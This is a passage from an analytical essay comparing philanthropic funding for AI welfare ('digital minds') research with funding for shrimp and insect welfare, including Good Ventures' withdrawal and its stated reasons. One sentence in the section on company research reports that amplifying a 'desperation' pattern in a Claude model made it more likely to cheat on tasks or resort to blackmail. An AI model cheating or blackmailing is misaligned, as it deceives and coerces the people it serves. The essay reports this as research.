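| Grants for applied work | No size stated | Typically $50,000 to $2 million |
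| Research fellows paid through a university | $55,000–$100,000 a year | $55,000–$120,000 a year |
| Research fellows paid directly | $80,000–$125,000 a year | $80,000–$150,000 a year |
| Length of research fellowships | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Career fellowships | Living stipend | Living stipend, for a few months to a year |
| Deadline | 9 July 2025 | 24 July 2026 |
| Awards and total paid | No public figure | No public figure |

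A single grant at the top of the 2026 range would match Open Philanthropy's largest grant to Shrimp Welfare Project and be more than twice Eleos's 2024 income. But Longview's page for the call does not give the total budget. It also lists no awards, which is unsurprising less than three months after the deadline. The range is evidence of the grant sizes Longview was willing to consider, but Longview may have made no grants near the top.

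The type of research changed more than the application process did. In Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Freitas-Groff wrote that valence, the good or bad quality of an experience, seemed especially neglected compared with whether AI systems are conscious. He also wanted more research on whether models can report accurately on their own internal states, and on how trade between AI agents would affect any interests those agents may have.

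Longview was also interested in testing measures such as letting a model leave a conversation, and in whether these measures create unintended risks. Similar work on animals would count as welfare science. Testing whether leaving a conversation benefits a model is much like testing a shrimp stunner, except that the evidence for sentience is stronger in shrimp. Longview said it was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind, so some of the work closest to the question of whether AI can feel may have been harder to fund in this round.

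### Coefficient Giving since October 2025

It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has recommended any digital minds grants since Good Ventures reopened to them. In its review of 2025, The Digital Minds Newsletter reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to supporting this work. Coefficient Giving no longer keeps a central grants database, so it could have made a grant without leaving an obvious public record.

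Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI and plans some work on digital rights, is a borderline case. Longview and Coefficient Giving have both endorsed it and are recommending it to donors, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It asked for $2.4 million to cover its basic budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. The totals here exclude Forethought because only part of its work concerns digital minds and it gives no separate budget for that part. An endorsement is also not a grant, and Coefficient Giving may have recommended Forethought for reasons unrelated to digital minds.

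### Money for animals and AI together

The largest gift in the field is also the hardest to classify, because it supports research on both animals and AI systems. In May 2024, The Navigation Fund gave $5 million and Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic, gave $1 million to endow the NYU program, which then became the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The center studies the consciousness, sentience, and moral, legal and political status of both groups.

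A university invests an endowment and spends a small part of it each year so that the fund lasts indefinitely. At a typical payout of 4 to 5 percent, the $6 million gift to NYU's center provides $240,000 to $300,000 a year. Eleos spent almost exactly $300,000 in 2024. The endowment therefore pays for about the same amount of work each year as Eleos's budget, although the gift is twenty times as large as that budget.

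Estimates of total funding for digital minds depend heavily on how one counts the gift. The table below adds the gift to the $785,000 in other digital minds grants with published amounts from 2024, namely the donations to Eleos and the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant.

| How to count the endowment | Digital minds, 2024 | Added to the animal side |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gift, all to AI | $6.79 million | $0 |
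| Whole gift, half to each field | $3.79 million | $3 million |
| One year's payout, all to AI | $1.03–$1.09 million | $0 |
| One year's payout, half to each field | $0.91–$0.94 million | $0.12–$0.15 million |

The largest total for AI is more than seven times the smallest. How the endowment is counted also affects the total for animals, because half of the gift is nearly four times the $784,000 in animal grants for sentience research over about five years. Someone who counts the whole endowment could reasonably say that the largest donation for animal sentience research in this period came from a gift that most people associate with AI.

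The yearly payout is the better measure of how much work each field can do. Averaging the gift over five years, as one might with an ordinary grant, would give $1.2 million a year, which is four to five times what the center can draw from it. The full $6 million is the right measure of how much money the donors chose to give to this work instead of something else.

Splitting the payout in half is only a convention. The center's best-known recent work appears to lean towards AI, and its director, Jeff Sebo, gave a talk in 2026 on the next steps for AI welfare. But that impression comes largely from a newsletter about digital minds, which would naturally cover the center's animal research less.

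Rethink Priorities says its core budget for 2026 is $7.5 million, which covers global health, animal welfare, surveys, and a programme that includes AI and digital minds. It has also started an AI Cognition Initiative. In reply to a question, it said its staff expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all of it from donations designated for that purpose. It has not given a comparable figure for digital minds, so the AI total also excludes its spending in that area.

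A 2026 funding call is easier to classify, although its description mentions both AI and animals. It offered money to help animal advocates use AI and prepare for its effects on farming, such as automated monitoring of livestock. The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and Stray Dog Institute contributed. The organisers expected to be able to use about $500,000 well and were open to up to $200,000 in further donations, which suggests that they already had about $300,000. None of this money was for the welfare of AI systems, so all of it counts as animal funding. The call is also the clearest example since late 2025 of Coefficient Giving funding work on AI and sentient beings, and someone searching carelessly could mistake it for a digital minds grant.

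### Company research and neuroscience

Anthropic probably spends more on AI welfare than Eleos did in 2024, but it has not published a budget. A team of five researchers paid at the top of Eleos's advertised salary range would cost about $2.1 million a year. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, whom Eleos listed as president in its first tax return, to work on AI welfare, and it has run a fellowship programme that includes the subject, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter. Will and colleagues reported that in 2026 Anthropic had Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist review its model Claude Mythos.

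AI companies' own spending on welfare research should not count as philanthropy. Anthropic doesn't choose between AI and animals when it sets its research budget, and if it closed its welfare programme, the savings would be unlikely to go to animals. Counting company spending would also make the comparison unfair, because the animal total leaves out what farms and retailers spend on stunners and better conditions. Donors should still consider company spending when judging whether the field is neglected, because that depends on how much work is already happening, whoever pays for it.

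Welfare research also can't be cleanly separated from the rest of a company's work. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside a Claude model that correspond to emotions and affect what it does. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail. These experiments are useful both to people interested in AI welfare and to people who only want the model to behave safely.

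Company money can still reach the charities in these records. If Anthropic pays Eleos for its reviews, the fees will appear in Eleos's accounts, where a reader could mistake them for donations. Eleos reported no income from services in 2024, so its first return does not have this problem. Gifts from companies to outside groups should count when the amounts are known. Conscium, a machine consciousness company, provided the seed money for PRISM, a partnership for research into sentient machines, but the newsletter that reported the gift did not include the amount.

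Counting the Astera Institute's neuroscience programme as digital minds funding would change the totals far more, because it would make up nearly all of the field's total. Astera plans to spend over $600 million in the next decade on research, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, into how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. That is about $60 million a year, or more than ten times the yearly average of the animal grants.

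The programme studies brains, so it does not belong in the total for digital minds. A better theory of consciousness could help researchers assess AI systems, but it could help them assess shrimp and fish just as much. The animal total also leaves out general neuroscience. Still, if even 1 percent of the programme's money went to questions about AI, that would be about $600,000 a year, twice what Eleos spent in 2024.

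Grants from the digital sentience work that Astera took over from The Navigation Fund count as funding for digital minds, but they should be kept separate from the neuroscience programme.

### Yearly totals

Only four entries in the list of digital minds funding have public amounts.

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount ($) | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Navigation Fund | NYU center | May 2024 | 5,000,000 | Research and outreach on animals and AI |
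| Polaris Ventures | NYU center | May 2024 | 1,000,000 | Research and outreach on animals and AI |
| Unnamed donors | Eleos AI | 2024 | 762,000 | Sentience research, advice to companies |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Not named here | Dec 2024 | About 23,000 | Research |
| Digital Sentience Consortium | Fellows and projects | 2025 | Not public | Research, training, applied work |
| Conscium | PRISM | By 2025 | Not public | Research and outreach |
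| Longview and its donors | Fellows and projects | 2026 | Not public | Research, training, applied work |

A low yearly estimate counts only the published amounts. A high estimate also includes guesses for the rest, and Macroscopic's spending is the most important unknown. If its roughly $30 million in 2025 grants were split evenly among the three aims that EA Forum lists, AI welfare would get about $10 million. That figure is on the high side, because Macroscopic's own profile also includes animal welfare and AI policy.

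Longview, the other large unknown, directed over $50 million in 2025 and mentioned digital sentience among the fields it had helped to start, but gave no breakdown. The high estimate assumes that Longview's donors and The Navigation Fund together gave $2.5 million in a year, the same amount as the consortium's unfunded proposals. There is no strong reason to expect the two amounts to match.

| Source of money | Low estimate | High estimate |
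|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | $0.30 million (2024 spending) | Assumed to come from the funders below |
| NYU endowment | $0.12 million (half of a 4% payout) | $0.30 million (all of a 5% payout) |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $0.02 million | $0.02 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No public amount | $10 million (a third of its 2025 grants) |
| Longview's donors and The Navigation Fund | No public amount | $2.5 million (assumed) |
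| **Digital minds, yearly total** | **$0.4 million** | **$12.8 million** |
| **Animals, yearly average** | **$5.7 million** | **$7.1 million** |

The animal figures divide the $28.7 million in sorted grants by five years, and the higher one adds the $6.6 million in mixed awards.

The low total for digital minds is a reliable minimum, but it is almost certainly too low for 2025 or 2026 because it leaves out the consortium and any growth at Eleos. The high total depends almost entirely on Macroscopic. If AI welfare received a tenth of Macroscopic's grants instead of a third, the total would fall from $12.8 million to $5.8 million, nearly the same as the lower animal figure. Whether digital minds or animals received more money in 2025 therefore depends on how this one Swiss foundation divided its budget, and it has not published that breakdown.

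Staffing provides a rough check on the high total of $12.8 million. In mid-2025 only a few dozen people worked on digital minds full time, and 40 people at $150,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Some of them worked for companies, which would lower philanthropic spending, while conferences, computing and part-time researchers would raise it. A total of a few million dollars fits this estimate better than $12.8 million does, though the field has grown since then.

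The animal total is more trustworthy because most of it comes from individual grants with a date and a recipient. It leaves out private giving, so it is still more likely to be too low than too high. It is also a five-year average, and Good Ventures was a major funder for most of that period, so it may not be a good guide to 2026.

Much of the animal money paid for campaigns, so the comparison is different for sentience research alone. Animal grants for this research averaged about $0.16 million a year. Adding half of the smaller NYU payout raises this to $0.28 million, compared with $0.44 million for digital minds on the low estimate. Some of Eleos's budget went to advising companies, so the two fields could have received nearly equal research funding on that estimate. With the consortium's fellowships included, digital minds probably received much more.

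## The reasons funders have given

Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 probably affected these totals more than any other decision, and no other funder has explained a similar choice as fully. Its reasons appear in a short announcement, a forum post by Alexander Berger, and many comments in which Dustin Moskovitz answered critics.

### The June 2024 announcement

According to *An update from Good Ventures*, the abandoned sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, so no whole programme would close. Good Ventures would also, by default, stay out of new causes in the near term. The foundation had added many areas in a couple of years while raising its giving towards a rate that would eventually spend down its fortune. It had underestimated how much of its leaders' time each area would take, and now wanted fewer strategies, with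 its leaders feeling "more bought in" to them.

Like Berger, the foundation described the choice as its own. It told grantees, as almost any departing funder would, that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also admitted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities for impact to others. That admission is more informative, because a foundation trying to do as much good as possible has little to gain from making it.

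The dollar value of 5 percent depends on what counts as annual grantmaking. Good Ventures Foundation's tax filing for the year to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists grants paid and a higher figure for grants on its books, including money promised but not yet paid. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax data, covers grants for the following year.

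| Measure of annual grantmaking | Total | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid, year to June 2023 | $320.9 million | $16.0 million |
| Grants on the books, year to June 2023 | $369.4 million | $18.5 million |
| Grants, year to June 2024 | $357.5 million | $17.9 million |
| Good Ventures' own total for 2023 | About $579 million | $29 million |

Good Ventures' own total is much larger, probably because other bodies, such as donor-advised funds, award part of the couple's money. The ceiling was therefore between $16 million and $29 million a year.

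The known grants for invertebrates and wild animals totalled roughly $3.6 million a year, far below that. Shrimp Welfare Project and Crustacean Compassion had together been getting about $1.4 million a year, Wild Animal Initiative $2 million, and New York University's wild animal programme up to about $0.2 million. Rethink Priorities also lost funding, but the amount is not public. Either Good Ventures left other areas where it had been spending much more, or the exits came to well under 5 percent.

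Nobody involved claimed that Good Ventures was short of money. It held $7.9 billion in June 2024 and had received $801 million in contributions over the previous year, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a record of its tax filings. The $3.6 million was less than 1 percent of what it spent on charity that year.

### Which areas Good Ventures left

In *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* on the EA Forum, Berger (2024) gave research on whether digital minds might be moral patients as one example of an area the foundation would not fund. A commenter named other areas and thought the list was close to complete for animals, but knew less about other fields. Later events support the animal entries, since New York University received an exit grant and Wild Animal Initiative published its own account of losing the funding.

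Berger called digital minds a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring. Digital minds may therefore have fallen under the pause on new causes and not counted towards the 5 percent. Researchers on digital minds mainly lost a potential funder, whereas shrimp charities lost one they already had. However, a commenter a few months later thought the change had cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for digital sentience, though they called that estimate speculative.

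Open Philanthropy was also more public about seeking other donors for digital minds. Berger asked anyone interested in funding that research to get in touch, and he offered to advise any philanthropist who wanted to put more than $1 million a year into new causes. He did not mention shrimp, insects or wild animals. One commenter asked how donors who cared about those animals were supposed to learn that the funding was ending.

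Some animal groups prefer to avoid publicity, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a donor who read only Berger's post would have learned about a funding gap for AI systems but not about one for shrimp.

An anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to leave these areas. The commenter had heard that managers told staff to stop the work and did not suggest looking for another donor to pay for it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy would be willing to fund such work if a new donor appeared, and the commenter then accepted that it was more open to this than they had thought. The rumour is weak evidence that people inside Open Philanthropy supported Good Ventures' decision, and it does not contradict Berger's account of who made that decision.

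### Moskovitz on insects

Moskovitz gave insect welfare as his example of a cause he was funding without much conviction. The money could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs, and after long thought he was still not persuaded that insects were the better choice. He thought he could be persuaded, but he preferred to see someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel". He wrote that the sums were small but kept growing, and that farm animal welfare had more and more small areas like this one.

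He did not say what he doubted. A donor might think that insects probably can't feel, that they feel very little, or that charities have no good way to help them. Sentience research could change the mind of a donor who doubts that insects can feel, but one who doubts that charities can help them would need to see better projects.

Moskovitz's comment also applies to shrimp only by inference. Work on shrimp and chickens is funded from the same budget, so his reasoning extends easily to shrimp. But the same budget also covers work on fish, which Good Ventures kept funding. Moskovitz didn't explain why fish and shrimp were treated differently. It might be because the evidence that fish can feel is stronger, or because people already accept that fish have some claim to decent treatment.

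Moskovitz credited Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, with leading the couple to farm animal welfare and AI, which he thought other advisers would probably not have mentioned. As the portfolio grew, he kept deferring to Open Philanthropy's advice on smaller areas until, he wrote, "it became too much".

### Moskovitz on digital minds

Moskovitz gave different reasons for avoiding digital minds. He initially wrote that work in this area created problems for the effective altruism movement and for him and Tuna. He said it encouraged people to think that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later retracted part of this comment, saying that readers had universally misunderstood what he meant to affirm.

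Moskovitz then wrote that he had not meant to argue against the work, and said that digital minds belonged within the circle of moral concern. He understood that the field needed little money at that stage, and he hoped for a funder who would also do the intellectual work and explain it to the public. Good Ventures was already more than fully occupied with AI safety. Other commenters argued that the research could wait until more capable AI could help with it, but Moskovitz did not give that as a reason.

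He was unsure whether insects were a good use of money, while for digital minds he mainly wanted someone else to take on explaining them. If he meant what he wrote, evidence that AI systems could be conscious would not have been enough to bring Good Ventures into the field in 2024, because he already accepted that they might matter. A second funder willing to speak in public might have been more likely to bring it in.

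### Costs that money does not cover

Moskovitz wanted readers to consider constraints besides reputation, including energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he thought were more limited than money. His example from outside effective altruism was his anxiety about possible retribution for the couple's work in national politics, which he believed in and was still doing.

One commenter asked why Good Ventures, which had delegated much of its grantmaking to Open Philanthropy, could not delegate these burdens too. Moskovitz had once proposed a similar arrangement, in which Good Ventures would endow an independent grantmaker and tell critics that it had no control over the grants. His team told him that critics would hold the couple responsible anyway, and he thought they were right.

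He had already seen this happen in San Francisco, where many residents blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. According to Moskovitz, their only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. He had not voted for Boudin himself. A public clarification helped only a little. The case supports his claim that delegation doesn't remove blame, but it involved an elected official in the couple's own region, and few people are likely to be as angry about funding for shrimp stunners.

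### The dispute over "PR risk"

Oliver Habryka was Moskovitz's most persistent critic in the thread. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and he had a stake in the new policy because it also cut Lightcone off from Good Ventures' money. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Tuna did not consider the abandoned areas valuable, and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that they wanted to avoid work that could hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might cause other problems.

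Moskovitz rejected the first guess, writing that he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation, meaning after allowing for the chance that the work achieves nothing. He called the second guess basically right, but he and Habryka then argued about what he had agreed to. Moskovitz had taken the words after "or" to include costs other than reputation, and he complained that people kept projecting "PR risk" onto everything he wrote. Habryka replied that he, too, had meant more than public relations.

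Habryka doubted that research on digital minds would harm anyone's reputation much, because thoughtful people would see why the question matters. He also argued that a community trying to control AI systems is misguided if it refuses to ask whether those systems have moral value. He thought Good Ventures was mistaken about donors, too. He said unusual subjects such as insect suffering had helped draw wealthy people into the movement, including Jed McCaleb, who finances The Navigation Fund.

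Moskovitz found that claim about donors counterintuitive and thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. McCaleb's giving fits Habryka's account, since The Navigation Fund endowed the NYU center a few weeks before the exit and later replaced much of the money for invertebrates. His giving shows that an unusual cause can attract a large donor, but not how many other donors stayed away because of such causes.

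Other commenters disagreed about the reputational danger itself. One pointed out that most hostile coverage of effective altruism over the previous year had concerned subjects that Good Ventures was still funding, especially catastrophic risks from AI. Another said that his well-educated friends found it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds, and that he could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley caring for robots while real beings suffered. Past coverage can't settle the question, because donors who worry about their reputation want to stop funding a subject before it attracts bad press.

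A third commenter argued that shrimp stunning could attract money only because effective altruists had once been willing to pursue strange ideas. If so, a funder that avoids odd causes today may miss the best opportunities of the next decade. Moskovitz said that Good Ventures would still fund plenty of weird things. But he thought that "less is less" with publicity, so doing fewer controversial things would reduce criticism.

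Reputation was clearly one of Moskovitz's reasons, though he was right that "PR risk" is too narrow a summary of them. His *Terminator* example was about how the public would understand AI safety. Some of his strongest language had little to do with shrimp or digital minds. When he wrote that he didn't want to discover he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed, he was arguing about the rationality community (the network around LessWrong) and the people it was willing to host.

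### Limited time, lack of conviction or reputation

Public statements show which reasons a donor will defend, but they are weaker evidence of which reasons decided the matter. Moskovitz said he would explain less about particular decisions because critics used every detail against him, so he may have had unstated reasons for dropping an area. He also spoke for only one of Good Ventures' two donors, and the other, its president Tuna, may have weighed things differently. Some checks are still possible, because each explanation implies something about what the foundation should have kept or dropped.

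The foundation's records support its claim that it was short of time. Its grants rose from 108 in 2020 to 493 in 2024, according to Grantable. Its 2023 filing lists no employees paid more than $50,000 and says Tuna and Moskovitz each worked there an average of one hour a week. The one-hour figure is probably a formality, since Moskovitz described spending some energy on almost every cause. But a couple with no grantmaking staff of their own could easily struggle to follow nearly 500 grants a year.

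Limited time explains why Good Ventures cut something, but not why it cut these areas. One commenter asked why digital minds would take more of Good Ventures' leaders' time than technical AI safety research. If Good Ventures had only wanted to save time, it could have merged small grants or stopped funding one large, demanding field.

Lack of conviction explains the insect decision well. Moskovitz stated his doubt plainly, even though his audience included people whose work depended on his money. Doubt explains the decision on digital minds less well, because he said he took them seriously. If Good Ventures had cut only what its leaders doubted, reputation and stress would have been irrelevant, yet he kept bringing them up.

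Concern about reputation might explain why the couple withdrew from digital minds, but they continued political work that was probably riskier for them personally than any grant to a shrimp charity, and they kept funding the AI safety work that attracted much of the hostile press. Public criticism alone evidently wasn't enough to make them leave a field.

The best explanation combines all three, and Moskovitz came close to giving it himself when he wrote that the cuts were to areas that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential". He and Tuna had too many areas to follow, so they kept the ones for which they were willing to endure trouble. The national political work was painful, but he believed in it. Insect work was probably less painful, but he was not convinced that it was better than the alternatives. Digital minds are the hardest to explain this way, because he accepted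 their moral importance. He seems not to have been convinced that Good Ventures in particular should fund work on them when AI safety was a more important use of the same people's attention.

The decision also affected grants outside the named areas. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up the foundation's limited attention. A project on an unusual subject could therefore lose its chance of funding without appearing in grant records or on any list of areas the funder had left.

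### The reopening in October 2025

Berger announced on 1 October 2025, in a comment under his original post, that work on digital minds was eligible for funding again. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which of its teams would handle the work or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would judge proposals in the other newly eligible areas case by case. Berger didn't think any of this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly turn to other donors.

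He gave no reason for the reversal. One plausible cause is that funding work on digital minds had become easier to justify. When Longview announced the consortium in May 2025, Zach Freitas-Groff noted that 22 of the 123 pages in the document Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models dealt with the models' potential moral patienthood. A foundation that funds research on the subject looks less eccentric when an AI company discusses it at such length. Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic were also publicly funding the field by then, so Good Ventures would no longer have had to defend it alone.

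The second explanation can't be enough on its own, because invertebrate charities had also found new funders and Good Ventures did not return to them. This difference in treatment fits Moskovitz's comments from 2024. If he avoided digital minds mainly because of the burden of explaining them, a lighter burden would remove the obstacle. But a new co-funder for insects would not show him that they were a better use of money than chickens. This is an inference from two decisions and a few comments, and Tuna may have had her own reasons for either decision.

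Berger's comment left out invertebrates, and there is no public sign that Good Ventures has since reopened to funding work on them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that the organisation did not want to lose its willingness to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics", but this general statement doesn't commit any donor to funding work on shrimp.

Funding for work on fish continued. For its 2026 call on fish slaughter, Coefficient Giving promised $4,000 to each of up to 125 applicants whose initial outlines met its standard, and planned to invite between 5 and 30 of them to submit full proposals. Running such a contest takes a lot of staff time, so Coefficient Giving was willing to put effort into an unusual animal project, though the work fell to its own staff more than to Moskovitz and Tuna.

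Another donor could still fund invertebrates through Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. Two percent of that would exceed the $3.6 million a year in known grants that Good Ventures stopped making. It is unclear whether any of the $200 million has gone to shrimp or insects.

### Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures

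Making the case for digital minds in its 2026 call for proposals, Longview wrote that leading researchers thought AI models might soon have morally relevant features such as sentience. Because there was no reliable test for such features, Longview worried that people might ignore AI systems that can suffer, or become attached to systems that feel nothing and be harmed economically or psychologically as a result. It also worried that society might make lasting choices about the position of AI before the science improves.

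Part of this case holds even if no AI system ever becomes sentient. Courts and governments would still have to deal with people who believe their chatbot is conscious, and research could help these institutions respond sensibly. Better stunners, by contrast, do shrimp no good if shrimp feel nothing. A donor who thinks sentience is equally unlikely in shrimp and in AI could therefore still prefer Longview's programme, although part of the money would be benefiting humans.

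Longview shares one of Moskovitz's worries, writing that excessive sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce the risks they pose. Moskovitz saw the risk of confusing the public as a reason for Good Ventures to keep its distance, but Longview treats poor public understanding as a reason to spend money. It offered grants for testing messages, tracking public opinion and finding experts the public would trust. It preferred applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI, and said it was more interested in rigorous work than in advocacy for a particular view.

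The other half of Longview's argument is that work on digital minds is neglected. Freitas-Groff, its lead on digital minds, wrote in 2025 that he had thought the area seriously overlooked for years, and Longview considers the amount of research far too small. It also asked individual applicants what they would do without its money. For career fellowships, it gave priority to people who could not easily pursue the work otherwise. If applicants answer honestly, their answers are a more direct test of whether a grant changes anything than the size of the field is. Freitas-Groff said that Longview was looking for much the same work in its 2026 round as in the one before.

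In the consortium's 2025 call, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund said they wanted to build the field of digital sentience and support work with practical effects in the near to medium term. Funders can agree on such priorities for different reasons, so the joint text is better evidence of what they wanted to fund than of why each wanted to fund it.

Macroscopic's other grants, on AI conflict and malevolent misuse, suggest that it may regard the mistreatment of AI systems as one of several ways advanced AI could lead to terrible outcomes. The Navigation Fund's support for both the NYU center and the invertebrate groups seems to reflect a concern for any being whose sentience is uncertain, whether animal or digital. But it could just as well have supported the invertebrate groups, former Open Philanthropy grantees, to spare them a sudden loss of funding.

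None of the three argued in these calls that a dollar does more good for AI systems than for shrimp. A call for proposals addresses people who already want to work on the subject, so a funder writing one has no need to compare that subject with another. Moskovitz's remark about insects and chickens comes closest to a direct comparison, but it concerned only animals.

EA Funds justified the Animal Welfare Fund's 2025 grant to Rethink Priorities by describing insects, shrimp and wild animals as the most numerous and most neglected animals that human activity affects, numbering in the trillions. Its case for Crustacean Compassion was narrower. EA Funds said the charity was the main group driving policy for decapods in Britain, that its reports covered companies responsible for 90 percent of the country's retail trade in them, and that more than two-thirds of those companies had adopted welfare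 policies where none existed before. A donor with Moskovitz's doubts might find this second argument more persuasive, because it at least answers the worry that charities have no good way to help. The first argument depends on the assumption that each insect has some moral weight.

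## How neglected each field is, by money and by staff

EA Funds defended its invertebrate grants partly by calling these animals neglected, and Longview says much the same about digital minds. Neglect is a reason to give because people working on a problem tend to take the best opportunities first. Later money pays for weaker ones, so a dollar should achieve more in a field that has received little.

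### The formula

The usual version of this argument comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, multiplies three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they spend on it. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more dollar brings. A dollar adds a millionth to a budget of $1 million but only a ten-millionth to a budget of $10 million, so neglectedness is 1 divided by R, the resources already in the field:

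value of the next dollar = scale × tractability ÷ R

A constant is missing, but it cancels when a donor compares two fields.

Dividing by R is right only if every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, meaning that benefit grows with the logarithm of R. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why many fields might work this way. Suppose a field has about equal numbers of problems that take ten, a hundred and a thousand days to solve, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold step in difficulty takes ten times as much work as the last and brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of new drugs, which the United States has approved at a roughly steady rate while spending on research grew exponentially.

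He expected the rule to fail in young fields such as insect welfare and digital minds. He cited Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in new ones. If one field has a quarter of another's resources, an extra dollar there achieves twice as much on a square-root curve and four times as much on a logarithmic one. Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default but assumed that returns diminish more slowly for the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*.

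### When neglect misleads

Some fields are too small to absorb much money. Around 2019, Rethink Priorities estimated that effective altruists spent $150,000 to $300,000 a year on all invertebrates. Dividing by such low current spending gives the next dollar a very high value. Yet Rethink Priorities did not recommend spending tens of millions, because nobody knew which species could feel or what would help them, and very few researchers were available to study these questions. It saw this as good news for donors, who could cheaply fund everything the field could use.

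The Arthropoda Foundation gave about $160,000 to seven studies in 2025, according to *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs* (Fischer, 2025). That was more than its founders had forecast in the foundation's *Help fund insect welfare science*. Fischer, who helps choose the grants, wrote that the foundation had no staff but could support two to four times as many studies with more money. Four times as many would cost about $640,000 a year at the 2025 average of about $23,000 a study. Fischer was appealing for donations, but even that amount is small by the standards of the funders in this field.

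Some problems bring benefits only once the work is finished. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives the example of a vaccine, which protects nobody when it is 90 percent complete. If finishing it takes a fixed amount of work, an early hour is worth no more than a late one. Each shrimp-stunning machine, by contrast, helps the animals that pass through it. A test for sentience in AI systems may be closer to the vaccine, since companies could easily ignore a half-validated one. The essay also argues that groundwork can make later work more valuable by revealing where the good opportunities are.

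It adds that the formula breaks down completely in an empty field, where R is zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. For insects, that assumption would put funding at roughly three times the known amount and cut the estimated value of another dollar by two-thirds.

A field can also be small because progress is hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think such attempts would fail. Neglect is therefore a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, such as not caring about those affected. Rethink Priorities blamed some of the neglect of invertebrates on disgust and fear, which are also bad reasons. But *Digital minds governance* observes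 that philosophers have studied consciousness for centuries without reaching consensus, which is a fair reason to expect slow progress on whether AI systems or insects can feel.

### Staff counts

The available staff counts are guesses. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) thought that fewer than 50 people worked full time on digital minds, with funding probably in the low millions of dollars. For insect welfare, he repeated a figure of 10 to 15 full-time workers that someone had given him, and said he did not know how accurate it was.

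80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* gave an older guess for digital minds, putting the number in 2024 at "maybe only a few dozen people". It counted only those who focused on the most important questions and left out many philosophers and scientists who study consciousness more generally. A few dozen could mean 30 or 50, so we can't tell from the two guesses whether the field grew in between. The estimates also depend heavily on who is counted. About 150 people attended the Eleos conference on AI consciousness and welfare, and counting all of them would triple Birnbaum's figure.

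Spending gives a rough check on the number of people working on insects. Rethink Priorities expected to spend $915,000 on invertebrates through 2026, enough to pay for about eight years of staff time at $120,000 a year. A total of 10 to 15 people across all organisations is therefore plausible, although some of the money is for shrimp.

If the two fields have equal scale and tractability, then under the formula one more person working on insects is about 3 to 5 times as valuable as one more person working on digital minds (50/15 ≈ 3.3 and 50/10 = 5). The ratio falls to about 2 on the square-root curve and to between 1.6 and 1.8 on the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell.

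Errors in the counts could matter more than the choice of curve. Even for AI safety, a much larger and better-documented field, McAleese (2025) estimated 1,100 full-time workers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, while Birnbaum guessed a few thousand. If the counts for insects and digital minds could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the advantage of an insect worker could be anywhere from 0.8 to 20. Just before giving the figure of 10 to 15, Birnbaum wrote that the two fields probably had similar numbers of people, in which case an insect worker would have no advantage.

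The staff comparison is also more useful to someone choosing a job than to a donor. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its staff. If returns are logarithmic, the value of another worker then depends on how many workers the field already has, and the value of another dollar depends on how much money it has, so the funding comparison matters most to a donor.

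### Longview's claim about the size of the field

Longview wrote in its 2026 call that the amount of research on AI sentience is "at least an order of magnitude smaller than it ought to be". The claim covers research on which features go along with sentience and whether AI systems have them, which is only part of the digital minds field. Longview did not say how it worked out the right amount.

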